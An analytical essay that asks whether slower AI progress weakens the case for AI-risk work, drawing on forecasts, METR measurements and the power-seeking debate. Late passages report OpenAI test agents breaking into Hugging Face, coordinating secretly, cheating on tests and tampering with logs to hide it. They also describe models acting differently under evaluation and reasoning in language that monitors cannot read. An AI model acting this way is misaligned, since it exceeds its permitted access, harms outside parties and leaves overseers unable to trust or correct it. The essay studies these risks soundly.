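# Would slower AI progress weaken the case for working on AI risk?

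## What "slower AI progress" means and what is in dispute

AI risk work aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from leading to disaster. It includes technical research on controlling AI systems and policy work on how companies and governments should handle them. Its main concern is *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress or by being able to take power from humans. The worst outcome would be an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI systems might cause one if they are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their designers and users did not intend. According to the best-known argument in the field, capable misaligned systems would tend to seek power. People might also cause one by using AI to seize power for themselves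 or to design a weapon such as an engineered virus.

People who argue for working on AI risk often begin by saying that AI is improving fast and transformative AI may be only years away, so there is little time left. The obvious reply is that progress may be slower, in which case the work can wait, or the danger was smaller than it looked. The strength of that reply depends a lot on what "slower" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

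### Late arrival, slow takeoff, slow diffusion

"Slower" AI progress can mean a later *arrival date*, a slower *takeoff* or slower *diffusion*. The arrival date is when transformative AI first exists. Someone who expects it in 2060 rather than 2030 has what the field calls "long timelines". Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Diffusion is the spread of a capability through firms, governments and daily life after it exists.

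Advanced AI could arrive late and still have a fast takeoff. Suppose researchers miss some crucial idea for thirty years and find it in 2056, when the world has far more computing hardware than it has today. Companies could run millions of copies of the new system and set them to improving AI. AI might then far surpass human ability within a year, which would badly surprise anyone who had correctly predicted slow progress over the previous thirty years.

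The reverse is also possible. AI could take over AI research in 2028 and still improve at a modest pace, because every new idea needs a long experiment on scarce chips. Recent evidence on this case comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and put the company's recent progress at about twice the historical rate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered what this implies for arrival and for takeoff separately, and reached a different answer for each.

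Davidson moved strongly towards earlier arrival dates because AI was already better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. He changed his view of takeoff only moderately. He describes takeoff as a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. An "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability, requires the loop to be strong enough to speed up over time even with a fixed amount of computing power. The doubling so far is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments blocks any large speed-up. The shortage could still start to limit the speed-up a little later, which Davidson thinks was always the more plausible version of the worry.

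Diffusion can lag behind both. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups about the American economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expects substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, against a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0%. Even in a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses humans at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expect growth of only around 4%, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. Slow diffusion is a natural explanation for such moderate effects from big advances, but a few hard-to-automate jobs holding back the rest of the economy would produce much the same growth figures.

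### How people rank problems, and where urgency comes in

The question of whether to work on AI risk is a question about priorities, since the same people could work on malaria or climate change. The usual test comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has three parts. *Scale* is how much good it would do to solve the problem. *Tractability* is how far extra effort goes towards solving it. *Neglectedness* is how little work the problem receives, and so how much one more person can add. Multiplied together, they give the good that one more person does:

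(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in work) × (percentage increase in work ÷ one extra person)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. An AI catastrophe may never happen, so scale has to include the catastrophe's probability as well as its size.

Neglectedness is the easiest part to quantify. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, set out its case for AI risk in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026). The article estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important risks. If the figure is 3,000, one more person adds about 0.033% to the workforce. The World Health Organization alone employs over 8,000 people, so a new recruit there adds about 0.012% to its staff and a smaller share to public health as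 a whole.

The formula compares problems at a given moment, so it leaves out urgency, which is whether work on a problem does more good now than the same work would do later. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, research that begins in 2035 is too late to help with the transition, so anyone who wants to help has to do it now. If it arrives in 2070, a person could spend twenty years on malaria and then switch to AI, with a much better idea of what the dangerous systems will look like. By then many others may have joined the field, and each newcomer would add less.

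A late arrival date mostly weakens the case for acting now and does not change the size of the eventual catastrophe. A slow takeoff or slow diffusion might make the catastrophe less likely, because people would have time to notice mistakes and correct them. That would reduce the scale of the problem, and the passage of time would not reverse that reduction. Two people who both say that AI progress is slower than the alarmists think can therefore be disputing different parts of the case.

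### What 80,000 Hours claims and what it concedes

The main argument in the 80,000 Hours article leans heavily on speed. AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields; this could transform society as radically as farming or industry did; the change could be extremely fast, especially if AI automates AI research; a rapid transformation would create severe problems, some of them existential; and work on those problems is tractable but neglected. 80,000 Hours distinguishes two ways in which speed matters here, namely how long people have until very capable systems exist and how fast those systems then change the world. (The latter covers both takeoff and diffusion.)

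Some of the article's arguments also don't depend on rapid transformation. A system that excels only at biotechnology could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, regardless of how well it does office work. AI systems could deceive and undermine people in a society that otherwise looks much like today's.

What if transformative AI is many decades away? 80,000 Hours discusses this in terms of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which it means AI that can compete with humans at almost all cognitive tasks, or at least the most economically valuable ones. Its answer is that AGI would still transform the world and create unprecedented challenges whenever it came, but that the work would be less urgent, because there would be more time to prepare. It still thinks many people should focus on AI risk now, and gives three reasons:

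- Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so somebody has to prepare for the chance that it comes very soon.
- Some of the problems may take a long time to solve. Deep technical questions could need many years of research, and some policy problems might require redesigning institutions.
- People who could help a lot in ten years' time need to start building their expertise now, especially if they are early in their careers.

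These reasons are not equally strong for someone who believes progress will be slow. Uncertainty is a strong reason for someone who thinks 2060 is likely and 2030 is possible, but it has no force for someone who has ruled out 2030. The argument from long lead times holds even if everyone knows when the systems will arrive, provided that useful work can begin before then. It has some historical support, since about fifty years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the 2015 Paris Agreement, as 80,000 Hours notes elsewhere in the article. The career argument supports learning the field early, but much of the training, in machine learning or public policy for example, would be just as useful to someone who later chose a different problem.

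Besides its concession about urgency, 80,000 Hours says that if advanced AI does not change the world very much or very fast, it would take that as a sign that the risks are lower and easier to adapt to, though still not zero. This could happen, it says, if AI workers fail to produce better AI workers, or if shortages of chips, energy or data make each new generation of systems slow to build. Tasks that only people can do might also hold up the rest, or economic progress might depend on institutions and culture more than on ideas and labour. It admits that this uncertainty makes it harder to weigh AI against other causes such as factory farming, but argues that the stakes justify preparing for a fast transformation even at a probability of 10%.

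The remaining dispute, which is narrower than the one people usually have, is about how much of the case slower progress would leave, and whether that is enough to put AI ahead of the other things a person could work on. An organisation that ranks AI as the world's most pressing problem accepts that slower progress weakens the case, since the work is less urgent if AI arrives late and the risk is lower if its effects are slow or modest. A critic can accept that some danger remains.

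### How fast AI is moving in December 2026

The most widely used measure of pace is METR's *time horizon*. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need to complete the tasks it solves with 50% probability. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

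The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

The time horizon on software tasks would need a little over six doublings to go from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. At the current rate, that happens in the autumn of 2028. If each doubling took twice as long, it would happen in the summer of 2030, and if each took four times as long, in 2034. Halving the pace would therefore delay this milestone by only about two years, even though everyone in the industry would experience it as a slump. The trend could change, and a year-long horizon on software tasks may or may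 not amount to transformative AI.

The trend's doubling time looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to about four months of progress at the present rate. Fithian cautions against treating equal multiples as equal achievements, having found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

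The bigger doubt concerns work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried models on tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so taken alone it would put everyday research use a year and a half behind the benchmark. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the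 extrapolations imply. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and a good argument for slower progress would start with this evidence.

Forecasts differ much more than the measurements do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is at the early end. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them with the shortest timeline had given only even odds of AI able to replace those researchers arriving before 2029. The largest cause of the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. That is a somewhat weak basis, because METR itself would not be surprised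 by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted.

A panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction, gives dates at the late end of the range. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Because these dates assume that such AI arrives this century,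 the experts' overall probability by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

A system could be dangerous well before it met the panel's high bar. But the height of that bar explains little of the disagreement, because Lifland and colleagues think AI might meet an even higher one next year by beating top experts at virtually everything. The survey's timing may explain more. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's November reports, and its forecasts were already falling behind events. Its experts expected the longest horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured one of just over 3 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

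Even so, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, observed in 2025 that "long" timelines had come to mean ten or twenty years. 80,000 Hours (2025) quotes her remark that "even the skeptical view implies we're in for a wild decade or two." The panel's medians are a little later, but someone who is 25 today will be 49 in 2050, with a good part of their career left.

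## The power-seeking argument with its dates removed

The best-known argument for AI risk is about what happens once AI systems reach a certain level of ability, and it applies in much the same way whether they reach it in 2030 or 2100. The standard version comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* draws heavily on it, and critics of the argument tend to start from it too. Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI was by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He added that the main arguments don't require the systems to arrive in any particular period.

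### Six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, and military or business strategy. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

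This requirement is weaker than most definitions of AGI. A system could meet it by being very good at hacking and strategy, even if it were useless at poetry. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, does not meet it because it models only the game of Go.

Each of the six premises has a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. Developers will be able to build APS systems at a price they can afford (65%).
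2. Companies, governments or others will have strong incentives to create such systems and put them to use (80%).
3. Safe APS systems, meaning ones that would not seek power in unintended ways, will be much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
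5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The lowest figures are for the third and fifth premises. On the third, Carlsmith thought that developers might make a lot of progress just by training strongly against any power-seeking they could observe, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems in advance unless the systems hid them. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control. People might well start to respond effectively after damage on that scale.

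His doubt about the second premise is now the most outdated. He gave a 20% chance that planning and strategic awareness would not be very useful, and noted in 2021 that existing AI systems lacked at least one of the two. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long software projects, so 20% would be hard to defend today.

### Why so many aims give a reason to seek power

The usual argument that a system built to do a job might try to gain power over people is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals. A system whose only aim is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers. It would stop proving theorems if someone switched it off, and would probably prove fewer if someone changed its aim. So it has some reason to acquire resources, stay switched on and protect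 its aim, even though it doesn't value these things for their own sake. The same reasons would apply if its aim were to make paperclips or company profits.

Carlsmith argues that if an APS system plans in pursuit of a flawed objective, people should expect it, by default, to seek power in unintended ways in at least some situations. In his example, an AI system runs an electrical grid that is meant to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send power only to town A during certain storms. People in town B could suffer badly, but the harm stops there and the operators can fix it. The system becomes more dangerous if it also seeks power, for example by hacking into other computers to improve its planning or by resisting when the operators try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith expects such behavior because a system that avoided it would have to repeatedly skip steps that it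 understands the world well enough to recognize as useful. He accepts that training might produce this habit, since developers will punish visible power-seeking, but it seems to him "a delicate dance".

Humans look like a counterexample to the argument, because nearly everyone could use more money and influence but hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Carlsmith replies that this has a lot to do with people's circumstances. They are roughly as capable as the people around them, they face laws and social pressure, and many ways of gaining power would violate their own ethics. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are terrible, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system far more capable than the people around it would have many more easy opportunities to gain power.

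All of this reasoning is about the relation between a system's abilities, its aims and its situation. Nothing in it refers to a year.

### What a later date does to the numbers

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. The table shows the running product with his figures, with the chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 lowered to 30%, and with their feasibility treated as certain.

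| Running product after premise | First premise at 65% | First premise at 30% | First premise at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 30% | 100% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 52% | 24% | 80% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 20.8% | 9.6% | 32% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 13.5% | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 5.4% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 5.1% | 2.4% | 7.9% |

Lowering the first premise from 65% to 30% cuts the risk by 2070 from about 5% to about 2.4%. The risk once such systems become feasible stays at 7.9%. (If one also takes it as given that there are strong incentives to build them, it is 9.9%.)

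Whether the other 2.7 percentage points of risk are avoided or only postponed depends on what the sceptic thinks will happen after 2070. If APS systems are certain to arrive eventually, the risk is only postponed, and the total over all time is still 7.9%. If there is instead a 30% chance they arrive by 2070, a 35% chance they arrive later and a 35% chance they never arrive, the total is 65% of 7.9%, or 5.1%, the same as the original estimate. People who expect slow progress often leave it unclear whether they mean "later" or "never", and this matters more for the argument than the exact date.

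A figure of 30% is also very sceptical by current standards. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a roughly 60% chance that AI will outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2065. An APS system has to do a good deal less than that.

The calculation makes the big assumption that the other five probabilities do not also fall with time. Carlsmith remarks that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim at. If a later arrival cut the probability of the third premise from 40% to 20%, the risk given feasible systems would halve to about 4%. Slower progress might change the fourth and fifth premises too. There is also a small complication in the other direction. The 2070 deadline formally applies to all six premises, so if APS systems became feasible in 2068, only two years would remain for everything else to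 go wrong. The 2070 figure would therefore leave out catastrophes that happened just after the deadline.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to above 10%. The note gives only the new total, but earlier dates cannot be the whole explanation. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, his other five figures would have given only 7.9%. He had said that he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the six premises, but adding two points would still leave him just short of 10%.

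All of these numbers are uncertain. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. A long chain of premises can also bias an estimate downwards, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. To check for this, he recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He conceded that this proved little, since he was by then used to thinking about six premises.

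Reviewers' estimates varied much more. 80,000 Hours reports that the researchers who reviewed the argument gave probabilities of catastrophe by 2070 ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a difference of almost four million times. Lowering the first premise from 65% to 30% roughly halves the total, and even lowering it to 1% would reduce the total only 65-fold. Unless the most sceptical reviewers thought APS systems were close to impossible, most of the disagreement must be about what happens after people can build them.

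### Power-seeking without an intelligence explosion

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk, treats the Problem of Power-Seeking as separate from the Singularity Hypothesis, which predicts an intelligence explosion once AI reaches human level. Many people associate the danger of AI with a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence, and reasonably conclude that there is no danger without one.

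Bales and colleagues divide the Problem of Power-Seeking into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, how they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy such systems. The Singularity Hypothesis, which is about speed, helps answer only the second question. Systems vastly more intelligent than people could presumably outmanoeuvre them, and a singularity is one reason to expect such systems to exist.

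But AI systems could also gain power without being vastly more intelligent than people. Software is easy to copy, so there could soon be an enormous number of systems that are each about as capable as a person, and if they cooperated, their numbers might be enough. People might also hand power over voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when a military puts AI in charge of its drones, and then there might never be a sudden seizure of power. Refuting the Singularity Hypothesis would rule out one route to power but would not rule out these two. Both probably give people more chances to notice what is happening, so the remaining risk may be smaller.

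Even without its dates, the power-seeking argument could be unsound, because AI systems might not seek power in 2030 or in 2100. Bales and colleagues describe several ways it might fail. Developers might build very capable AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. Some of the supposedly universal subgoals may not be universal. For instance, an AI system might avoid improving itself if it could not control the aims of its improved successor. Most importantly, human intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain which goals AI systems actually have, so what would be useful for most *possible* goals doesn't much matter.

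### The attempt to prove it, and what is wrong with the proofs

The most detailed attack on the argument comes from David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, begins by separating three claims that people tend to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
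- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Goal Realization is close to obvious, but the six-premise argument reaches its conclusion only with Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, showing that AI systems would find power useful isn't enough. One also has to show that they would care so little about everything else that they would accept the ruin of humanity to get it.

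Several researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence with "power-seeking theorems". A toy case illustrates the most influential one, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six different orders, and in four of them the highest reward is in a state that the agent can reach only by staying on. If staying on gave access to 99 states instead of two, it would be the better choice in 99% of the orders. So for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent that maximizes reward will avoid shutdown and keep its options open.

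Thorstad has five complaints about theorems of this kind. First, their conclusion is too weak, because an agent can stay switched on and keep its options open without ruling over anybody. Second, they assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. They count every ordering of rewards equally, which shows what would happen if developers applied no judgment, and so shows at most that developers should apply some. Third, some of the threats in the models would have simple technical fixes. Fourth, the models have what he calls a "wise fool" problem. The agents are clever enough to defeat humanity, yet the models represent their minds with simple reward-learning, which psychologists consider inadequate even for describing people. Fifth, many of the modelled agents have no moral understanding or motivation, although existing AI systems reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments.

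The complaint about designers is the most damaging, because the theorems rely on counting possible goals, and an AI system's goals aren't picked at random. The natural response is that developers don't choose those goals directly either. They reward behaviour, and the system may learn something they did not intend. One system got a reward for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

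Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that examples like these show only that *some* misalignment is likely, and a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is also misaligned. The argument needs a system that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or gives another goal enough weight to outweigh it. He thinks more capable systems with broader training are less likely to go wrong so crudely. He tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, by telling it to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up its research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

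That shows the model understood the objection, but it is much weaker evidence of what an AI system would do in the middle of a long task when nobody is asking it about ethics. A system could understand a moral code without being moved by it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a historian who knows exactly how slave owners in the American South justified themselves and has no inclination to agree with them. Still, Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those arguing for the risk. The known examples of badly learned goals mostly come from very simple systems, and none of those goals is close to one that would lead to humans losing control.

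### What survives of the idea

Tarsney (2025) gives the best reply to this criticism, though it is a partial one. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he agrees that the existing theorems depend on narrow assumptions about an agent's goals and surroundings, and he builds a more general version. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram in which every branch is either a choice or a chance event, until it reaches a final outcome. The agent is an expected utility maximiser, meaning it assigns each outcome a numerical value and always picks the option with the highest average value. Tarsney makes no assumption about which outcomes it values.

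Each position *t* in the tree gives the agent access to a set of lotteries L(*t*), where a lottery is a way of spreading probability over the final outcomes. The position is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery in the set:

u(*t*) = the highest u(*l*) of any lottery *l* in L(*t*)

Suppose position A offers every lottery that position B offers, and some others. Then u(A) is at least as high as u(B) for every possible set of values, because the agent can ignore the extra lotteries. In this sense, power helps with almost anything.

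Real choices are usually less clear-cut, because each option may offer things the other lacks, as with a choice between a large fortune and a seat in parliament. Which is better then depends on what the agent wants, so an observer who knows nothing about its aims cannot predict its choice. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. The claim that AI systems will seek power by default is therefore partly true but often useless for prediction.

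He finds it more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled almost everything could bring about almost any outcome, so gaining that control is the better option for nearly any aim. The theory is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of the systems that people have most reason to fear. Whether any AI system will ever be in that position depends on how far ahead of its rivals and of humanity it gets, which the date alone does not determine.

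This answers the charge that instrumental convergence has no sound general basis, but not the bank-robbery point. If an agent cares how it came to power, seizing power doesn't leave it with all its earlier options plus new ones, because every future that follows a violent takeover includes the takeover. An agent that cared enough about people would rank all of those futures low. Tarsney says that he is defending only one premise of the wider argument and is unsure whether aligning AI systems will be hard. He also doubts the standard arguments that advanced systems must end up as expected utility maximisers, even though his own results depend on that assumption.

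So the philosophical dispute is mostly about the third of the six premises, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. The usefulness of power to AI systems is a serious problem only if developers can't reliably give those systems a strong aversion to harming and overpowering people. No theorem will settle whether they can, and the behaviour of actual AI systems is better evidence.

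### How AI systems behaved in 2026

There is little evidence that current models seek long-term power. In a May 2026 report quoted by 80,000 Hours, METR found that no major AI company had reported a clear-cut case of AI agents doing so in real use or in training, although some companies check the agents' actions and written reasoning for it. METR also knew of no clear public evidence as of 19 May. In some laboratory demonstrations, models do try to preserve themselves or gain power, but METR considers these very limited evidence of how models would behave in realistic settings, because models often recognise an artificial test and sometimes play along. Google, for example, noted that its models sometimes take an evaluation to be a game in which they are supposed to commit sabotage.

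In July, *SysAdmin* (2026) similarly concluded that leading models with access to a computer system do not seek power to any substantial degree. To check that the test could catch such behaviour, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and they detected it easily. They did find 40 cases of power-seeking across all the models, which they take as confirmation that the risk is real. The low rate in one test environment is somewhat reassuring, but a company that runs millions of agents will still see such behaviour often.

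The Hugging Face incident, also in July, is harder to dismiss because nobody had staged it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its own AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the account that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave American senators. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually took part in breaking into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. They had developed ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, including by trying to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks.

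Carlsmith's 2021 examples of power-seeking included breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, coordinating illicitly with other AI systems and resisting monitoring. The OpenAI agents did all four, and as far as anyone can tell, they did so to get good results on a test. Access and secrecy were useful even for that petty aim, as instrumental convergence predicts. This makes the comparison with bank robbery look a bit less comforting than it did when Thorstad published it in June. The agents broke into a company's computers even though they could presumably have explained why doing so is wrong.

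In the terms of the philosophical debate, the incident is good evidence for Goal Pursuit but weak evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A system whose aim ends with a test has no reason to seek lasting control. Even 80,000 Hours accepts that there is no substantial evidence so far of AI systems that consistently pursue open-ended long-term goals, develop dangerous power-seeking tendencies unprompted, or systematically try to undermine human control.

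80,000 Hours warns against taking much comfort from this, because current systems are too weak to gain much from a bid for power and later ones may be better at concealing their intentions. This is a fair point, but it would be unsatisfying if believers in the argument could explain away every uneventful year. There is some independent reason to think concealment will get easier. Liu reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the same Senate hearing that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that people could not fully understand. He added that nobody yet has a reliable technical way to monitor such a system.

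Carlsmith's version of the argument is easier to test. He expected "a good number of warning shots" before any failure large enough to satisfy his fourth premise, which requires a trillion dollars of damage. The Hugging Face incident fits the description of a warning shot well, and it did far less damage than that. Such warnings were part of why he gave a 35% chance that the fourth premise would turn out false. But they help only if people have enough time to respond between the first warnings and the first systems capable of damage on that scale.

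## How speed raises or lowers the danger

People can act on fewer warnings if AI improves faster. As an illustration, suppose AI becomes dangerous once its time horizon on software tasks reaches 2,000 hours, about 6.2 doublings from today's 27 hours. Suppose too that a government needs 18 months to investigate a warning, agree on a rule and enforce it. At the current 3.6 months per doubling, dangerous AI arrives in about 22 months, which is enough time for one such response. At 12 months per doubling, it arrives in a little over six years, which is enough for four. One scenario in *METR Time Horizons* is a return to the older doubling time of seven months, which would allow two.

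How much the extra responses help depends on how much risk each one removes. If each removes half of the remaining risk, one response leaves 50% of it and four leave about 6%. If each removes only a tenth, one leaves 90% and four leave about 66%. Aviation became safe largely through repeated failure and correction, but this works only for failures that people notice and survive. If an AI system behaved well until people could no longer stop it, four rounds of fixing other problems might not help at all.

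Anthropic may already have been late to notice one warning, though the delay probably did no harm. The company publishes risk reports that cover, among other things, the danger from AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial speed-up in that research, and for citing a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about overall risk. The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that those models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time. Almost four months had passed since 15 July, or about one doubling. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data, so a legislature relying on public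 information would presumably have taken longer.

### Slower progress helps only if safeguards don't slow equally

If the government also relaxes in the slower world, and takes 60 months to respond instead of 18, it completes one response before dangerous AI arrives. That is no more than it completes in the fast world, despite the extra four years.

A little algebra makes the general point. Let *D*c be the amount of progress that separates today's AI from dangerous AI, and *r*c the amount AI makes each year. Let *D*s be the amount of work needed for adequate safeguards, and *r*s the amount people do each year. Dangerous AI arrives after *D*c/*r*c years and adequate safeguards after *D*s/*r*s years, so the safeguards come first only if

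*r*s / *r*c > *D*s / *D*c

The effect of slower AI progress on the danger depends on whether work on safeguards slows too. Suppose that at today's rates dangerous AI is two years away and adequate safeguards are four years away. If only AI progress slows by half, both arrive in year four. If work on safeguards also slows by half, they arrive in year eight, and the world is exposed for four years instead of two.

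Whether safeguards slow down along with AI depends on why AI has slowed. A shortage of chips would hold up safety experiments as well as work on better models. If researchers are instead stuck because they lack a new idea, safety researchers may have plenty of chips, but the systems they study may differ from the ones that eventually matter. A deliberate slowdown has the best chance of increasing safety progress relative to capabilities progress, because companies can move people and chips from making AI more capable to making it safer.

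Laws, court rulings and treaties mostly move at a human pace, however fast AI advances. Legislators can use AI to draft a bill in an afternoon, but they still have to persuade each other to vote for it. Institutions therefore have the most to gain from slower AI progress, provided they keep working. Technical safety researchers would gain less, because they would have weaker AI assistants.

80,000 Hours worries that automated research could produce powerful new weapons faster than people can build protections against their misuse. For example, a small team might be able to design a disease with AI's help, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured before it protects anyone. Even if AI sped up all laboratory research equally, trials and manufacturing would take about as long as before.

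### Capability and safety research at Anthropic

The best public measurement of *r*c at a single company is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working there full-time from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

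METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. So it is far from certain that the pace has doubled, and the result applies to well-specified tasks, which are weaker evidence about messy real-world work. But even the lowest figure means that progress has sped up a little.

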